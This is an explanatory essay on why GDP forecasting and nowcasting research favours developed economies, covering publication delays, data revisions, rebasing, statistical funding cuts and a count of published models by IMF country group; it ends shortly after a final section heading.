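# Why macroeconomic forecasting research concentrates on developed economies: data availability and its effect on model quality

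## What does a GDP forecast need?

Macroeconomic forecasters estimate how a whole economy will develop, especially how fast its output will grow. Finance ministries use these estimates to plan budgets, and central banks use them when setting interest rates. The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting, so the bread a household buys is counted, but the flour used to make it is not counted again. GDP is itself an estimate. In principle, total spending on final goods and services should equal the total income earned by producing them. In practice, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, finds a gap between the two totals because it calculates them from largely different data (BEA, 2024).

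Published forecasting models cover rich countries and some emerging markets far better than poor ones, as Akbal and Giannone (2026) point out in *Nowcasting Low-Income Countries Through Global Linkages*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. It is hard to judge whether missing data explains this imbalance without knowing what data forecasters have in a well-documented economy such as the United States.

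### Measuring growth

Forecasts usually concern real growth, the change in GDP after adjusting for inflation. Agencies state it in several ways, and the numbers can differ a lot. BEA quotes quarterly growth "at an annual rate", which is how much GDP would grow over a full year at that quarter's pace. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports annualized growth of 4.3 percent, which means that output rose by about 1.06 percent between the second quarter and the third.

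A year-on-year rate compares a quarter with the same quarter one year earlier. BEA's annualized quarterly growth rates for the four quarters to September 2026 were 0.5, 2.5, 2.2 and 4.3 percent (the 0.5 is the figure as it stood in June). Together they imply year-on-year growth of roughly 2.4 percent, a little over half the headline 4.3 percent for the latest quarter. Seasonal effects such as harvests and holidays mostly cancel out in year-on-year rates, but these rates react slowly to new developments because they also include growth from the three previous quarters.

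Growth for a calendar year is close to the average of its four year-on-year quarterly rates. If those are 2, 3, 4 and 3 percent, annual growth is about 3 percent.

All these figures come from the national accounts, the official statistics from which a country compiles its GDP. Rich countries and most emerging markets publish these accounts both quarterly and annually, while about a third of the world's countries publish them only annually, according to *Forecasting the Present in Developing Economies* (Kearns, 2025), an article in the IMF's magazine.

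### Why the first figure comes late

Statistical offices cannot observe GDP directly. They estimate it from surveys, administrative records such as tax returns, and data from private companies, which arrive at different times. According to the IMF's *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* (2017), compilers preparing the first estimate for a quarter may have only two of the three months of data for some series and none for others. They fill the gaps by extending recent trends or by using indicators that are available sooner but are less reliable. Quarterly surveys also tend to use smaller samples and simpler questionnaires than annual ones, which can draw on audited company accounts. Many countries run an even more thorough benchmark census every five or ten years. Statistical offices revise their GDP estimates as each new set of data arrives.

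Statistical offices publish GDP before their best data arrive and revise it later. Waiting would avoid most revisions, but the figures would be too infrequent to be useful. If the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) waited for its best source, the Economic Census, it would publish GDP once every five years.

Countries balance speed and accuracy differently when they publish GDP. The IMF's manual gives a limit of 45 days after the end of the quarter for early releases in statistically advanced countries, and gives two to three months as more common elsewhere. *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno, 2023) lists delays for the G7 countries of about four weeks in the United States and the United Kingdom, six in Japan and eight in Canada. France, Germany and Italy took six weeks until October 2015 and have taken four since.

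US GDP estimates follow a schedule regular enough to plan around. BEA publishes an "advance" estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second at 60 days and a third at 90, then updates the figures every autumn and overhauls them roughly every five years. But after the federal government shutdown of 2025, BEA cancelled the advance estimate for the third quarter, and in *Economic Release Schedule Updates* (2025) it moved the first estimate to December 23, twelve weeks after the quarter ended.

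GDP figures change between releases. For the first quarter of 2026, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 2.0 percent. BEA revised this to 1.6 percent in May, 2.1 in June and 2.5 in September. Economists call the data as they stood on a given date a vintage, so this quarter already has four vintages, each with a different value. BEA (2026) calculated that between 2000 and 2024 the growth rate changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, up or down, from the advance to the third estimate. Some revisions are much larger, such as the one for the third quarter of 2026, when growth went from 3.4 to 4.3 percent in under four weeks.

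### Forecasts and nowcasts

Because GDP figures come out late, a forecaster has to estimate the present as well as the future. An estimate of growth in the current or just-ended period, made before the official figure is out, is called a nowcast. In mid-October 2026, for example, the third quarter had ended two weeks earlier, but BEA would not publish a figure for it until October 29. An estimate of growth in that quarter or in the current one, the fourth, was a nowcast, while an estimate for 2027 was a forecast in the ordinary sense.

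Meteorologists first used the word "nowcasting" for predictions a few hours ahead. Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small introduced it to economics in a 2008 paper. Kearns traces the work back to 2002, when Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, asked Giannone and Reichlin whether one large model could use a large amount of data for both forecasting and policy analysis. They found that it could predict only the very recent past, the present and the very near future. Plentiful monthly data therefore help a forecaster estimate the current state of the economy, but they help much less in predicting it two years ahead.

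### What the model has to have

A standard model needs a long history of GDP itself. The simplest nowcasting tool, which central banks call a bridge equation, shows why:

GDP growth = α + β × indicator growth + error

The indicator might be industrial output. The forecaster finds the values of α and β that best fit past quarters, then puts in the latest reading. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, and industrial output is up 4 percent, the nowcast is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 percent. With only a few past quarters, a single strike or drought can change the estimate of β a lot. Three decades of quarterly accounts, which advanced economies have, provide 120 observations of growth, while annual accounts over the same period provide 30.

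The length of the record also limits the choice of model. In *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn (2025) concluded from simulations and case studies that simpler, linear machine-learning methods can beat traditional methods when the GDP series is long and indicators are plentiful. They recommend traditional methods for short series, which forecasters more often have.

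A forecast also needs indicator series, which move with GDP and appear earlier. American forecasters have monthly data on jobs, industrial production, trade, sales and housing, as well as business surveys. Other countries can use different indicators. Kenya's statistics office publishes GDP about three months after the quarter ends, but Kearns reports that the central bank starts its estimate after one week, using data on consumer spending. It adds remittances a week later, and has data on trade, money supply, tourism and electricity after about 40 days.

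Each series is published with its own delay, so the series in a dataset end on different dates. Economists call this uneven end of the data the ragged edge. According to BEA's *Release Schedule*, the agency will publish personal income and spending for December 2026 on January 28, 2027, and December's trade in goods and services on February 4. A forecaster working on January 29 will therefore have income and spending data through December but trade data only through November. A model must either forecast the missing months separately or, as dynamic factor models do, condense many series into a few common movements that it can estimate despite the gaps.

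A forecaster also needs old vintages of the data to test whether the model works. A test of how well it would have done on November 1, 2026 should use the third-quarter growth figure available that day, which was 3.4 percent. Using the later figure of 4.3 percent would give the model information that nobody had at the time. A vintage archive prevents this mistake, but the tester must still decide which figure to treat as the truth. For the first quarter of 2026, September's estimate of growth was half a point higher than the advance estimate of 2.0 percent, so a nowcast of 2.0 percent was exactly right by the advance estimate but half a point too low by September's.

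Where no archive exists, researchers often build "pseudo-vintages" by taking today's data and deleting everything a forecaster could not have seen on the chosen date. Akbal and Giannone do this using each country's own publication delay. The method reproduces the ragged edge but not the revisions, since the remaining numbers are today's corrected ones. Models therefore tend to perform somewhat better in such tests than they would have in real time.

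### Testing a forecast

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any historical data, so the fair check is an out-of-sample test, which compares the model's forecasts with observations that were not used to fit it. A forecaster might fit the model on data up to 2014, forecast 2015 and record the error, then add 2015 to the data, refit the model and forecast 2016, and so on to the present.

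The usual summary of forecast errors is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It is in percentage points of growth, and smaller is better. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 2 points counts as much as four errors of 1 point.

An RMSE is hard to interpret without a benchmark, because steady economies are easier to forecast than volatile ones. The usual benchmark is the random-walk forecast, which assumes that growth will equal its last known value. Theil's U is the model's RMSE divided by the random walk's, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate.

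Suppose growth was 3 percent last year and is 4, 6 and 5 percent over the next three years, while the model forecasts 5 percent for each of those three years.

| Year | Actual growth | Model forecast | Model error | Random-walk forecast | Random-walk error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | −1 |

The model's squared errors are 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.67, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is 0.82. The random walk's squared errors are 1, 4 and 1, which average 2 and give an RMSE of 1.41. Theil's U is 0.82 divided by 1.41, or 0.58.

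The model that beat the random walk predicted the same growth rate every year. It won because growth fluctuated around 5 percent, and the random walk repeated each fluctuation a year late. A Theil's U below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model predicted any change in growth. The random walk also tends to get worse when statistics are published late. If last year's figure is still unpublished, the last known value is two years old, and even a mediocre model can get a low U. It helps to look at the RMSE and Theil's U together and to check which growth rate they refer to, because quarterly growth at an annual rate fluctuates far more than year-on-year growth.

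### Which countries are which

The IMF sorts 197 economies into groups for its *World Economic Outlook*, the global forecast it publishes every April and October. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists 43 advanced economies, including the United States, Japan, the whole euro area, South Korea and Australia. The other 154 are "emerging market and developing economies", which the IMF divides by income and by how closely their finances are tied to the rest of the world. China, India, Brazil and South Africa are among the 95 emerging market and middle-income economies, and Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria are among the 58 low-income developing countries. Syria is in neither group, for lack of data. The advanced economies have 13.9 percent of the world's people and 39.4 percent of its output, adjusted for price differences between countries, while the low-income developing countries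 have 20 percent of the people and 4.5 percent of the output.

The IMF says its split between advanced and other economies is "not based on strict criteria", and other organizations group countries differently. The World Bank sorts them into four groups, from low to high income, by national income per person alone. It lists Poland and Chile as high-income, though the IMF classes both as emerging, and it lists Kenya and Nigeria as lower-middle-income. In July 2026 Jordan rose from the lower-middle to the upper-middle group. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) attributes this mainly to a rebasing, a recalculation of GDP with a newer base year and better sources, which showed an economy nearly 10 percent larger than earlier estimates. The World Bank's list for the year to June 2026 had only 25 low-income economies, so a study of "low-income countries" may cover 25 economies or 58,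 depending on which list it uses.

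## Which data do poorer countries lack, and why?

American forecasters have quarterly accounts going back decades, a first GDP estimate about a month after most quarters end, and monthly indicators for much of the economy. Forecasters in many poorer countries have none of these. Even where the figures exist, statisticians sometimes find they have underestimated the size of the economy by a third or more.

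### How often GDP appears

An annual-only economy publishes annual GDP but has no official quarterly series. By Akbal and Giannone's count, 34 percent of the world's economies were annual-only in 2025, only 42 percent had a quarterly series covering more than 20 years, and the other 24 percent had one covering 20 years or less.

The shortage is worst in the poorest countries. Of the 157 emerging and developing economies that Akbal and Giannone studied, 38 low-income countries and 28 emerging markets publish only annual figures. That is about two-thirds of all low-income countries and fewer than a third of emerging markets. Many of these economies are small islands such as Tonga and Grenada, but they also include Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each with more than 100 million people. Akbal and Giannone estimate that gaps in quarterly data keep forecasters from tracking economies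 with almost a quarter of the world's people and about 10 percent of its output.

*A global long-run quarterly GDP database* (Auer, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers quarterly growth rates for 148 economies. Akbal and Giannone's percentage implies that about 130 have official quarterly accounts. Part of the difference is probably because Auer also used releases from international sources and academic reconstructions.

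The number of annual-only economies is falling slowly. Akbal and Giannone list Kyrgyzstan, Bhutan and Cabo Verde as annual-only, but all three now have quarterly accounts. Kyrgyzstan's National Statistical Committee calculated quarterly accounts for 2019 to 2025 with help from an IMF expert and then began publishing every three months, according to Newsline's *National Statistical Committee publishes quarterly gross domestic product data for Kyrgyzstan* (2025). Bhutan released its sixth quarterly bulletin in May 2026, and IMF advisers helped to improve Cabo Verde's existing quarterly accounts, according to the IMF's *Data for Decisions Fund Progress Report* (2026). Moving all three to the quarterly group would lower the annual-only share by about 1.5 percentage points.

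A new quarterly series can contain less information than its length suggests. The National Statistics Bureau's *Quarterly Gross Domestic Product* (2026) explains how Bhutan's statisticians build theirs. For each industry they choose an indicator, such as sales or tax data, that has moved with the industry's annual output in the past. They then apply the indicator's growth to the last quarter of the previous year:

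output this quarter = output in last year's fourth quarter × (indicator this quarter ÷ indicator in last year's fourth quarter)

If an industry produced 200 million ngultrum in the fourth quarter and its indicator then rises 5 percent, the estimate for the first quarter is 210 million. When the annual figure arrives, the statisticians adjust the four quarters to add up to it, while keeping the indicator's pattern as far as possible. The bureau has published 45 quarterly growth rates this way, from 2015 to early 2026, but they are based on only 11 complete years of annual accounts. The accuracy of the movements within each year depends on the indicators.

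### How late the figures come

Akbal and Giannone give a median publication delay of roughly 90 days for countries with quarterly accounts. In their country list, the median is 65 days across all 126 quarterly publishers and about 85 days without the advanced economies, so the 90-day figure describes emerging and developing economies better than the whole world. Delays in economies with only annual accounts cluster around six months and one year, and nine of the 48 on the list took more than a year.

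| Economy | GDP published | Days from end of period to release |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Quarterly | 13 |
| United States | Quarterly | 30 |
| Kenya | Quarterly | 93 |
| Togo | Quarterly | 289 |
| Jordan | Quarterly | 374 |
| Somalia | Annually | 181 |
| Ethiopia | Annually | 375 |
| Eritrea | Annually | 522 |
| Cambodia | Annually | 701 |

If Eritrea and Cambodia keep to their latest pace, Eritrea will publish its 2025 growth figure in the middle of 2027 and Cambodia will publish its own in December 2027.

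Individual entries in the list may be unreliable. Akbal and Giannone give Uganda a delay of 259 days, but the IMF puts it at 80. They also list Lesotho at 4 days and Cameroon at 7, which would give both a shorter delay than Singapore. The broad pattern doesn't depend on these cases.

Akbal and Giannone could track 45 emerging and developing economies that publish GDP only once a year. Judging by each country's latest publication delay, 13 of them had no GDP figure more recent than 2023 in October 2025. An economist forecasting 2026 for one of these 13 first had to estimate growth in 2024 and 2025.

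### Missing indicators and short records

Monthly indicators could partly make up for late GDP figures, but they are scarce in the same countries. Akbal and Giannone report that low-income countries have sparse indicators and limited business surveys. Some statistical offices are now building a monthly index of overall activity instead of waiting for a full set of separate series. Ghana's statistical office published its first in October 2025, drawing on the sales that firms report for value-added tax. According to the IMF, the index generally agrees with Ghana's quarterly GDP, and the differences come mainly from the office's ad hoc adjustments to the quarterly figures.

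A monthly index of economic activity needs a recent GDP figure to anchor it. The Central African Republic has an experimental index of this kind, but its statisticians struggle to maintain it because recent annual GDP estimates are unavailable. Some countries lack even official inflation data, so the World Bank fills the gaps with a partly modelled series of food prices.

Short records are a separate problem, and a new quarterly series takes years to fix it. Kyrgyzstan's quarterly accounts begin in 2019, so by November 2025 they covered at most 27 quarters. That is enough for 23 year-on-year growth rates, eight of them from the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. Kyrgyzstan will not have 20 years of quarterly data until the end of 2038.

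### How good the published figures are

A country can publish GDP regularly and still measure it badly. Statisticians start from detailed data on the economy in one base year, then update the estimate with less complete data. As the base year ages, they miss new industries and give old ones too much weight. Rebasing to a more recent year can change the estimated size of the economy by far more than the nearly 10 percent change in Jordan.

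Updating the base year used to calculate GDP can sharply raise a country's estimate without any increase in production. Ghana's statistical service moved its base year from 1993 to 2006 in November 2010 and raised its estimate of GDP by more than 60 percent. Nigeria's moved from 1990 to 2010 in April 2014 and raised its estimate of GDP for 2013 by 89 percent, which put Nigeria ahead of South Africa as the largest economy in Africa by estimated GDP. More recently, Sierra Leone replaced its 2006 base year with 2018, which raised its estimate of GDP in 2018 by 56.4 percent, according to the IMF.

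Rebasing can distort a forecasting model's data if nobody adjusts the older figures. Suppose GDP was 100 in 2017 and 104 in 2018 on the old basis, and rebasing raises the 2018 figure by 56.4 percent, to 163. A data series that joins the old 2017 figure to the new 2018 one will show growth of 63 percent instead of 4 percent.

Statisticians can avoid the jump that a new base year causes in a GDP series by recalculating earlier years on the new basis, but the better sources usually don't exist for those years, so statisticians have to estimate. Mozambique, which recently moved its base year from 2014 to 2022, has so far made preliminary recalculations back to 2017. Sierra Leone's new series runs from 2018 to 2024, which gives a forecaster six annual growth rates.

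Growth rates can change too, because rebasing changes the weight of each industry. If telecommunications grow by 10 percent and everything else by 3 percent, overall growth is 3.35 percent when telecommunications make up 5 percent of the economy and 4.05 percent when they make up 15 percent.

Much of what rebasing adds is informal work, such as street trading, small farming and unregistered workshops, which leaves few tax or company records. In Sierra Leone, statisticians now attribute 64.7 percent of GDP to the informal sector. They based this estimate on a 2018 household survey of how many people worked in each activity and what they earned. For 2019 to 2024 they have only preliminary employment estimates.

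Informal output is especially hard to track from year to year. If the formal 35.3 percent of the economy grows by 6 percent and the informal remainder by 2 percent, the whole economy grows by 3.4 percent. Statisticians who have no recent survey and assume that informal businesses grow as fast as formal ones will publish 6 percent.

Price data also cause errors, because adjusting GDP for inflation requires a price index that covers the right goods and services. Services make up over 63 percent of the Philippines' GDP, but the country had no producer price indexes for them until February 2026, when the first two came out, for telecommunications and air transport. Its statisticians had often used consumer prices instead, which leave out what businesses and foreign customers pay. If the value of services rises 8 percent and their prices rise 5 percent, real growth is about 3 percent. An index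 that understates inflation as 3 percent would raise the estimate to about 5 percent.

Better data can also cause problems by changing past figures. In February 2026, India introduced a new GDP series with 2022–23 as its base year. It updated the series on August 31 after revising its indexes of producer prices and industrial production, according to IANS's *MOSPI releases publication on data, methodologies for compiling new GDP series* (2026). The new figures showed first-quarter growth of 7.8 percent. Some analysts attributed part of this growth to downward revisions of earlier figures, according to Mondal's *GDP revisions result of new, improved indicators, not correction of errors* (2026). The government replied that the revisions reflected improved indicators and did not correct mistakes.

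If output rises from 100 to 107, growth is 7 percent. Revising the earlier figure down to 99 raises growth to 8.1 percent, even if the revision makes the data more accurate. A model trained on the old figures was therefore fitted to a growth rate that has since changed.

### Why the data are missing

Many governments underfund statistics. Of the 135 countries carrying out a national statistical plan in 2025, only 59 percent had fully funded it, according to the UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era*. In sub-Saharan Africa the share was 15 percent.

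National accounts also need trained people, and small countries have few. Samoa's central bank has fewer than 90 staff. Kearns reports that its economics department, which produces the bank's nowcasts, expected to grow from eight people to ten. According to the IMF, staff turnover and reorganization in Uzbekistan disrupted the compilation of government finance statistics.

Whether a country publishes quarterly accounts depends on more than its income. Rwanda, a low-income country, publishes them after 81 days, while Aruba and Antigua and Barbuda, which the World Bank classes as high-income, publish only annual GDP and take more than 400 days to do so. Size probably matters as much as income, because a small island has to cover most of the same industries and produce most of the same surveys and price indexes as a larger country, with far fewer taxpayers to fund the work.

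Outdated censuses weaken the surveys that GDP estimates depend on. Statisticians use a census to choose which households to interview and to scale up the answers to the population. When the census is out of date, they may leave out new settlements and misjudge how many people work in each activity. In the ten years to 2024, 31 countries or areas held no population census, 14 of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. The reasons included the pandemic, lack of money, technical problems, natural disasters and political instability.

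War can stop statistical work altogether. The IMF regularly reviews its members' economies, but it held no reviews in Yemen for 11 years. It resumed them after its advisers helped Yemen's authorities compile basic economic indicators.

Some governments have the figures but don't want to publish them. Venezuela's central bank released no GDP data between early 2016 and May 2019, while the economy was collapsing. Argentina kept publishing, but in 2013 the IMF censured it for inaccurate inflation and GDP figures, and lifted the censure only in 2016. Governments can also have a financial reason not to update an old base year, because a country with higher measured income may lose access to cheap loans.

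Political interference is the hardest cause to measure because an outsider who sees a gap in the data usually can't tell whether the statisticians lacked money or the government withheld the results. The two problems need different remedies, since more funding won't help if a government refuses to publish.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Aid pays for much of the statistical work in poor countries. Aid for statistics from foreign governments, international organizations and other funders reached a record $1.14 billion in 2023, 57 percent more than in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division. No comparable total exists yet for 2025, but government aid of all kinds fell by 23.1 percent that year after inflation, the largest annual drop on record. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Government aid is projected to fall another 6.9 percent in 2026, according to the UN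 Statistics Division's *Partnerships for the Goals*.

The best evidence of how this affected statistics comes from a UN survey of national statistical offices in low- and middle-income countries, conducted between May and September 2025 (Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems*, 2025). Of the 65 offices whose answers it counted, 45 had lost funding since January 2025, including all 11 in low-income countries and 19 of the 22 in sub-Saharan Africa. Among the offices with cuts, 80 percent had lost money from or through international organizations, and 71 percent from their own governments.

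The cuts affected 181 surveys. Statistical offices cancelled about one in six of them and delayed about three in ten. Only around a third of the affected surveys in low-income and lower-middle-income countries were still running, compared with more than three-quarters in upper-middle-income countries. Some of the losses directly affect GDP estimates. About 40 percent of the offices with cuts reported harm to agricultural censuses and to administrative data. The cuts also affected labour force surveys.

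The survey probably doesn't give a reliable estimate for all poor countries. Only 68 of the 130 offices replied, and offices that had lost funding may have been more willing to answer. Some also replied in May, before they knew the full extent of their cuts. But even if every office that didn't reply had kept its funding, more than a third of the 130 would have lost some.

Training and technical help continue. The IMF's Data for Decisions Fund, which helps countries improve their economic statistics, supported work in 49 countries in the year to April 2026. It plans to spend $16 million in its next 18-month plan, up from $12.2 million in the previous one, but donors have signed agreements for only $23.7 million of its $45 million target. These sums are small beside the $1.14 billion of 2023, and advice on rebasing can't replace the data lost when a household survey is cancelled.

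### How the World Bank scores national statistics

Until 2020, the World Bank's Statistical Capacity Index gave researchers a single measure for comparing developing countries' ability to collect, compile and publish reliable statistics. It scored each country from 0 to 100 on 25 items in three groups, and the overall score was the average of the three group scores.

- **Methodology** covered the standards a country used, including whether its national accounts had a base year from the past ten years.
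- **Source data** covered whether it held censuses and household surveys often enough.
- **Periodicity and timeliness** covered how often and how promptly it produced important figures, such as GDP growth, poverty and child mortality.

A country with scores of 60, 50 and 90 would get an overall score of 67. The index left out rich countries, so it could not be used to compare them with poor ones. It gave little weight to whether the public could obtain the data. It had no separate item for quarterly GDP, though countries got credit for subscribing to the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, which requires quarterly accounts.

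Its successor, the Statistical Performance Indicators, covers rich and poor countries and has yearly scores from 2016. The overall score averages five parts, each scored from 0 to 100. The parts cover the use of a country's data, its data services (such as how openly it publishes), the statistics it produces, its sources (including censuses, surveys and administrative records), and its infrastructure (including laws, standards and funding).

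The newer index also has gaps. The World Bank wanted to measure how parliaments, researchers and civil society use statistics but has found no comparable data, so the score for use depends on whether international organizations can use a country's figures. The overall score covers statistics of every kind, so a country can raise it by publishing more health data or launching a better website, without releasing GDP figures any sooner.

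Countries score higher on both indexes if their GDP base year is recent, which makes large errors less likely, but neither index measures how accurate GDP is or how much a country later revises its growth figures. Forecasters can use the scores as a rough guide to the quality of a country's whole statistical system, but they are a poor substitute for examining its GDP data.

The average score on the Statistical Performance Indicators rose from 59 in 2016 to 70 in 2023, though the UN Statistics Division notes that low-income and lower-middle-income countries remain far behind high-income ones. These figures predate the 2025 cuts. Later scores may also be slow to reflect the damage, because the index counts censuses and surveys from several past years, so a country that cancels a survey now can keep its points for some time.

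## How far does forecasting research favour rich countries, and is missing data the reason?

Poor countries publish GDP less often and later than rich ones and have fewer monthly indicators, so one would expect economists to build fewer forecasting models for them. Other possible reasons are that journals may prefer papers about rich countries, few economists work in poor ones, and investors have little money at stake there. Counting the published models measures the gap and gives some evidence about its cause.

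### Which countries have published models

A footnote in the review of nowcasting by Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues lists 40 papers from 2008 to 2023. Ten of them model the euro area as a whole or a group of European countries, one covers Brazil, Russia, India, China and Mexico together, and each of the other 29 models a single country. Of the 20 individual countries covered, the IMF classifies 12 as advanced economies, eight as emerging markets and none as low-income developing countries.

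| Region | Advanced economies | Emerging markets |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, Czech Republic, France, Germany, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Russia, Turkey |
| North America | Canada, United States | none |
| Asia and the Pacific | Japan, New Zealand | China, India, Indonesia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | none | Brazil, Ecuador, Mexico |
| Middle East, North Africa and Central Asia | none | none |
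| Sub-Saharan Africa | none | none |

The papers cluster even more than the countries do. Thirteen of the 40 cover the United States or the euro area as a whole, and nine cover emerging markets. Size seems to matter as well as income. India has a paper of its own on the list, unlike Chile and Poland, which are much richer. Apart from Ecuador, the emerging markets on the list are all among the world's 20 or so largest economies.

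The footnote is only a sample of the field. *Future directions in nowcasting economic activity* (Stundziene, Pilinkiene and colleagues, 2024) found 193 articles on nowcasting in journals covered by Web of Science. The footnote also omits a good deal of work on poorer regions. *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas* (Saboin, Guerrero and Mazzocca, 2026) calls the Caribbean underrepresented, but it reviews six GDP studies from 2011 to 2023 that are missing from the footnote. Four cover groups of Latin American countries, one covers Suriname and one covers sub-Saharan Africa.

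Studies that use machine learning cover an even wider range of countries. In *Nowcasting Madagascar's real GDP using machine learning algorithms* (2023), Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana, who both work at Madagascar's finance ministry, list such studies for Albania, Bangladesh, Belize, Egypt, El Salvador, Georgia, Lebanon, Malaysia and Peru, among others. Their own model uses ten quarterly indicators.

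Other recent papers cover countries that earlier research had largely missed. In *Nowcasting GCC GDP*, Polo, Rollinson and colleagues (2025) built models for the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They describe the literature on the Middle East and North Africa as limited and cite two earlier studies, on Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Heenan, Lui and colleagues (2025) wrote *Nowcasting Real GDP in Samoa* with staff of Samoa's central bank. In *Nowcasting GDP Growth for Kenya*, Danov, Giannone and colleagues (2026) say they believe they are the first to build and test a nowcasting model for a low-income country. That can only be true of dynamic factor models, since the Madagascar paper came out more than two years earlier.

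Adding every country that these papers model, or name individually in their reviews, gives a wider count.

| IMF group | Economies in the group | In the 2023 footnote | In the wider count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 43 | 12 (28%) | 16 (37%) |
| Emerging market and middle-income economies | 95 | 8 (8%) | 28 (29%) |
| Low-income developing countries | 58 | 0 (0%) | 3 (5%) |

The three low-income countries are Bangladesh, Kenya and Madagascar. All the figures in the wider count are minimums, because the reviews don't name every country in the groups they cover. The study of sub-Saharan Africa would probably add several low-income countries, and the papers on groups of European countries would add advanced ones. Even so, emerging markets are not much less likely than advanced economies to have been modelled at least once, though they have far fewer papers each. Low-income countries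 are far behind both.

Akbal and Giannone reach a similar conclusion, describing "very limited systematic effort" for low-income and many developing economies. Danov and colleagues write that economists have devoted little effort to low-income countries. Giannone co-wrote both papers, so these judgements are not independent. He also told Kearns that nowcasting tools covered nearly the whole world economy while low-income countries had almost nothing. All three statements fit the count, but Giannone is himself building models to fill the gap.

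The imbalance looks smaller when measured by output. A set of models that excludes low-income developing countries can still cover most of the world economy, though it leaves out a fifth of the world's people.

### Annual models and unpublished ones

Some forecasting research on poorer countries doesn't appear in lists of nowcasting papers because it uses annual data to predict future years. *Forecasting Nigeria's Real Gross Domestic Product Using the ARIMA Model* (Oyelakun, Abdul-Azeez and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. An ARIMA model predicts a series from its own past values and past errors, so it needs no other indicators. Oyelakun and colleagues fitted the model to 39 annual figures for Nigeria's GDP, from 1981 to 2019, tested it on 2020 to 2024, and then projected GDP to 2030.

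They chose this method partly because developing countries often lack long, consistent series for several variables. Missing data can therefore affect which model economists build for a country, even when it doesn't stop them from building one.

Many of these papers also test their models weakly. Oyelakun and colleagues report that most earlier Nigerian studies focused on how well models fitted past data or on short-term accuracy, and that few put much effort into out-of-sample tests. Their own test has only five observations, one of them from the pandemic year 2020, so a single unusual year can decide the result. For example, a model that misses growth by 1 percentage point in four years and by 6 points in the fifth has an RMSE of 2.8, but without the fifth year its RMSE is 1.

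Central banks also build models that they never publish. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues write that almost every central bank in the world now has a nowcasting model. They cite no survey for this, and the central banks they give as examples are all branches of the US Federal Reserve. It also fits badly with Giannone's remark that low-income countries had almost no tools. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because several central banks in poor countries do have models:

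- In Rwanda, central bank staff present nowcasts in briefings before each quarterly meeting of the committee that sets interest rates, according to Kearns. The IMF's *Rwanda* (2025) describes a visit in October 2023 to improve the bank's models of GDP and inflation, which already existed. The visitors also helped staff to analyse how rainfall affects food crops and food prices.
- The Central Bank of Kenya had a nowcasting platform by April 2023, when IMF advisers came to repair and extend it, according to the IMF's *Kenya* (2024). The paper by Danov and colleagues came out almost three years later.
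- The Democratic Republic of the Congo is an annual-only economy, but Kearns reports that its central bank nowcasts growth. It uses copper and cobalt production and prices, the money supply, satellite images of lights at night and Google searches.

A count of published papers therefore understates how much forecasters in poor countries do. But an in-house model is less useful to outside economists than a published one, because they can't check its errors or adapt it for a neighbouring country. The IMF has supported the work of all three banks, so these cases may not be typical of poor countries.

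### Testing the data explanation

Akbal and Giannone attribute the gap to a lack of data. They argue that standard models rely on a steady flow of national figures, which low-income countries rarely have.

The recent papers on newly covered countries fit this explanation. The paper on Kenya uses 67 quarters of GDP, the one on Madagascar 64 and the one on the Bahamas 48. In the Gulf, the quarterly series range from 51 quarters in the United Arab Emirates to 68 in Bahrain. All of these countries had at least 12 years of quarterly accounts when they were modelled. Four papers are too few to establish a minimum, but if 12 years is roughly what economists want, Kyrgyzstan will have enough data at the end of 2030, and economies that publish only annual accounts will never have enough for this kind of model.

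The Gulf is a useful test because its economies are rich but their data are limited. Saudi Arabia's economy is larger than Norway's or New Zealand's, but its quarterly series starts only in 2011. The United Arab Emirates takes about 200 days to publish its figures, though the delay varies between emirates. Economists had done little modelling of the Gulf before Polo and colleagues, as one would expect if their choice of economies depends on long and timely series and not just on wealth.

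Other evidence suggests that having data is not enough for a country to be studied. By Akbal and Giannone's figures, about 80 economies have more than 20 years of quarterly GDP, four times the number of individual countries in the 2023 footnote. Studies of country groups and papers missing from the footnote account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Kenya shows the same thing over time. It has had monthly trade figures since 1998 and quarterly GDP figures since 2009, and Danov and colleagues describe its statistics as unusually good for a low-income country. It had 12 years of quarterly accounts by 2021 and its central bank had a working platform by 2023, but the paper did not appear until 2026. Missing data could explain why nobody published such a model in 2012, but it is a poor explanation for the last few years of the delay.

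Poor countries may also be harder to model even with good data. Dynamic factor models work best when one or two common movements drive most of an economy's indicators. Danov and colleagues point out that growth in low-income countries depends on weakly related shocks, such as commodity price swings, extreme weather, changes in aid and sudden policy reversals. A single common factor may miss much of this. Economists have less reason to build models they expect to perform poorly, and better data would only partly solve that problem.

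### Evidence from research in general

Economists have tested the data explanation on a much larger scale, but only for research in general. Neither of the two largest studies separates forecasting from other research.

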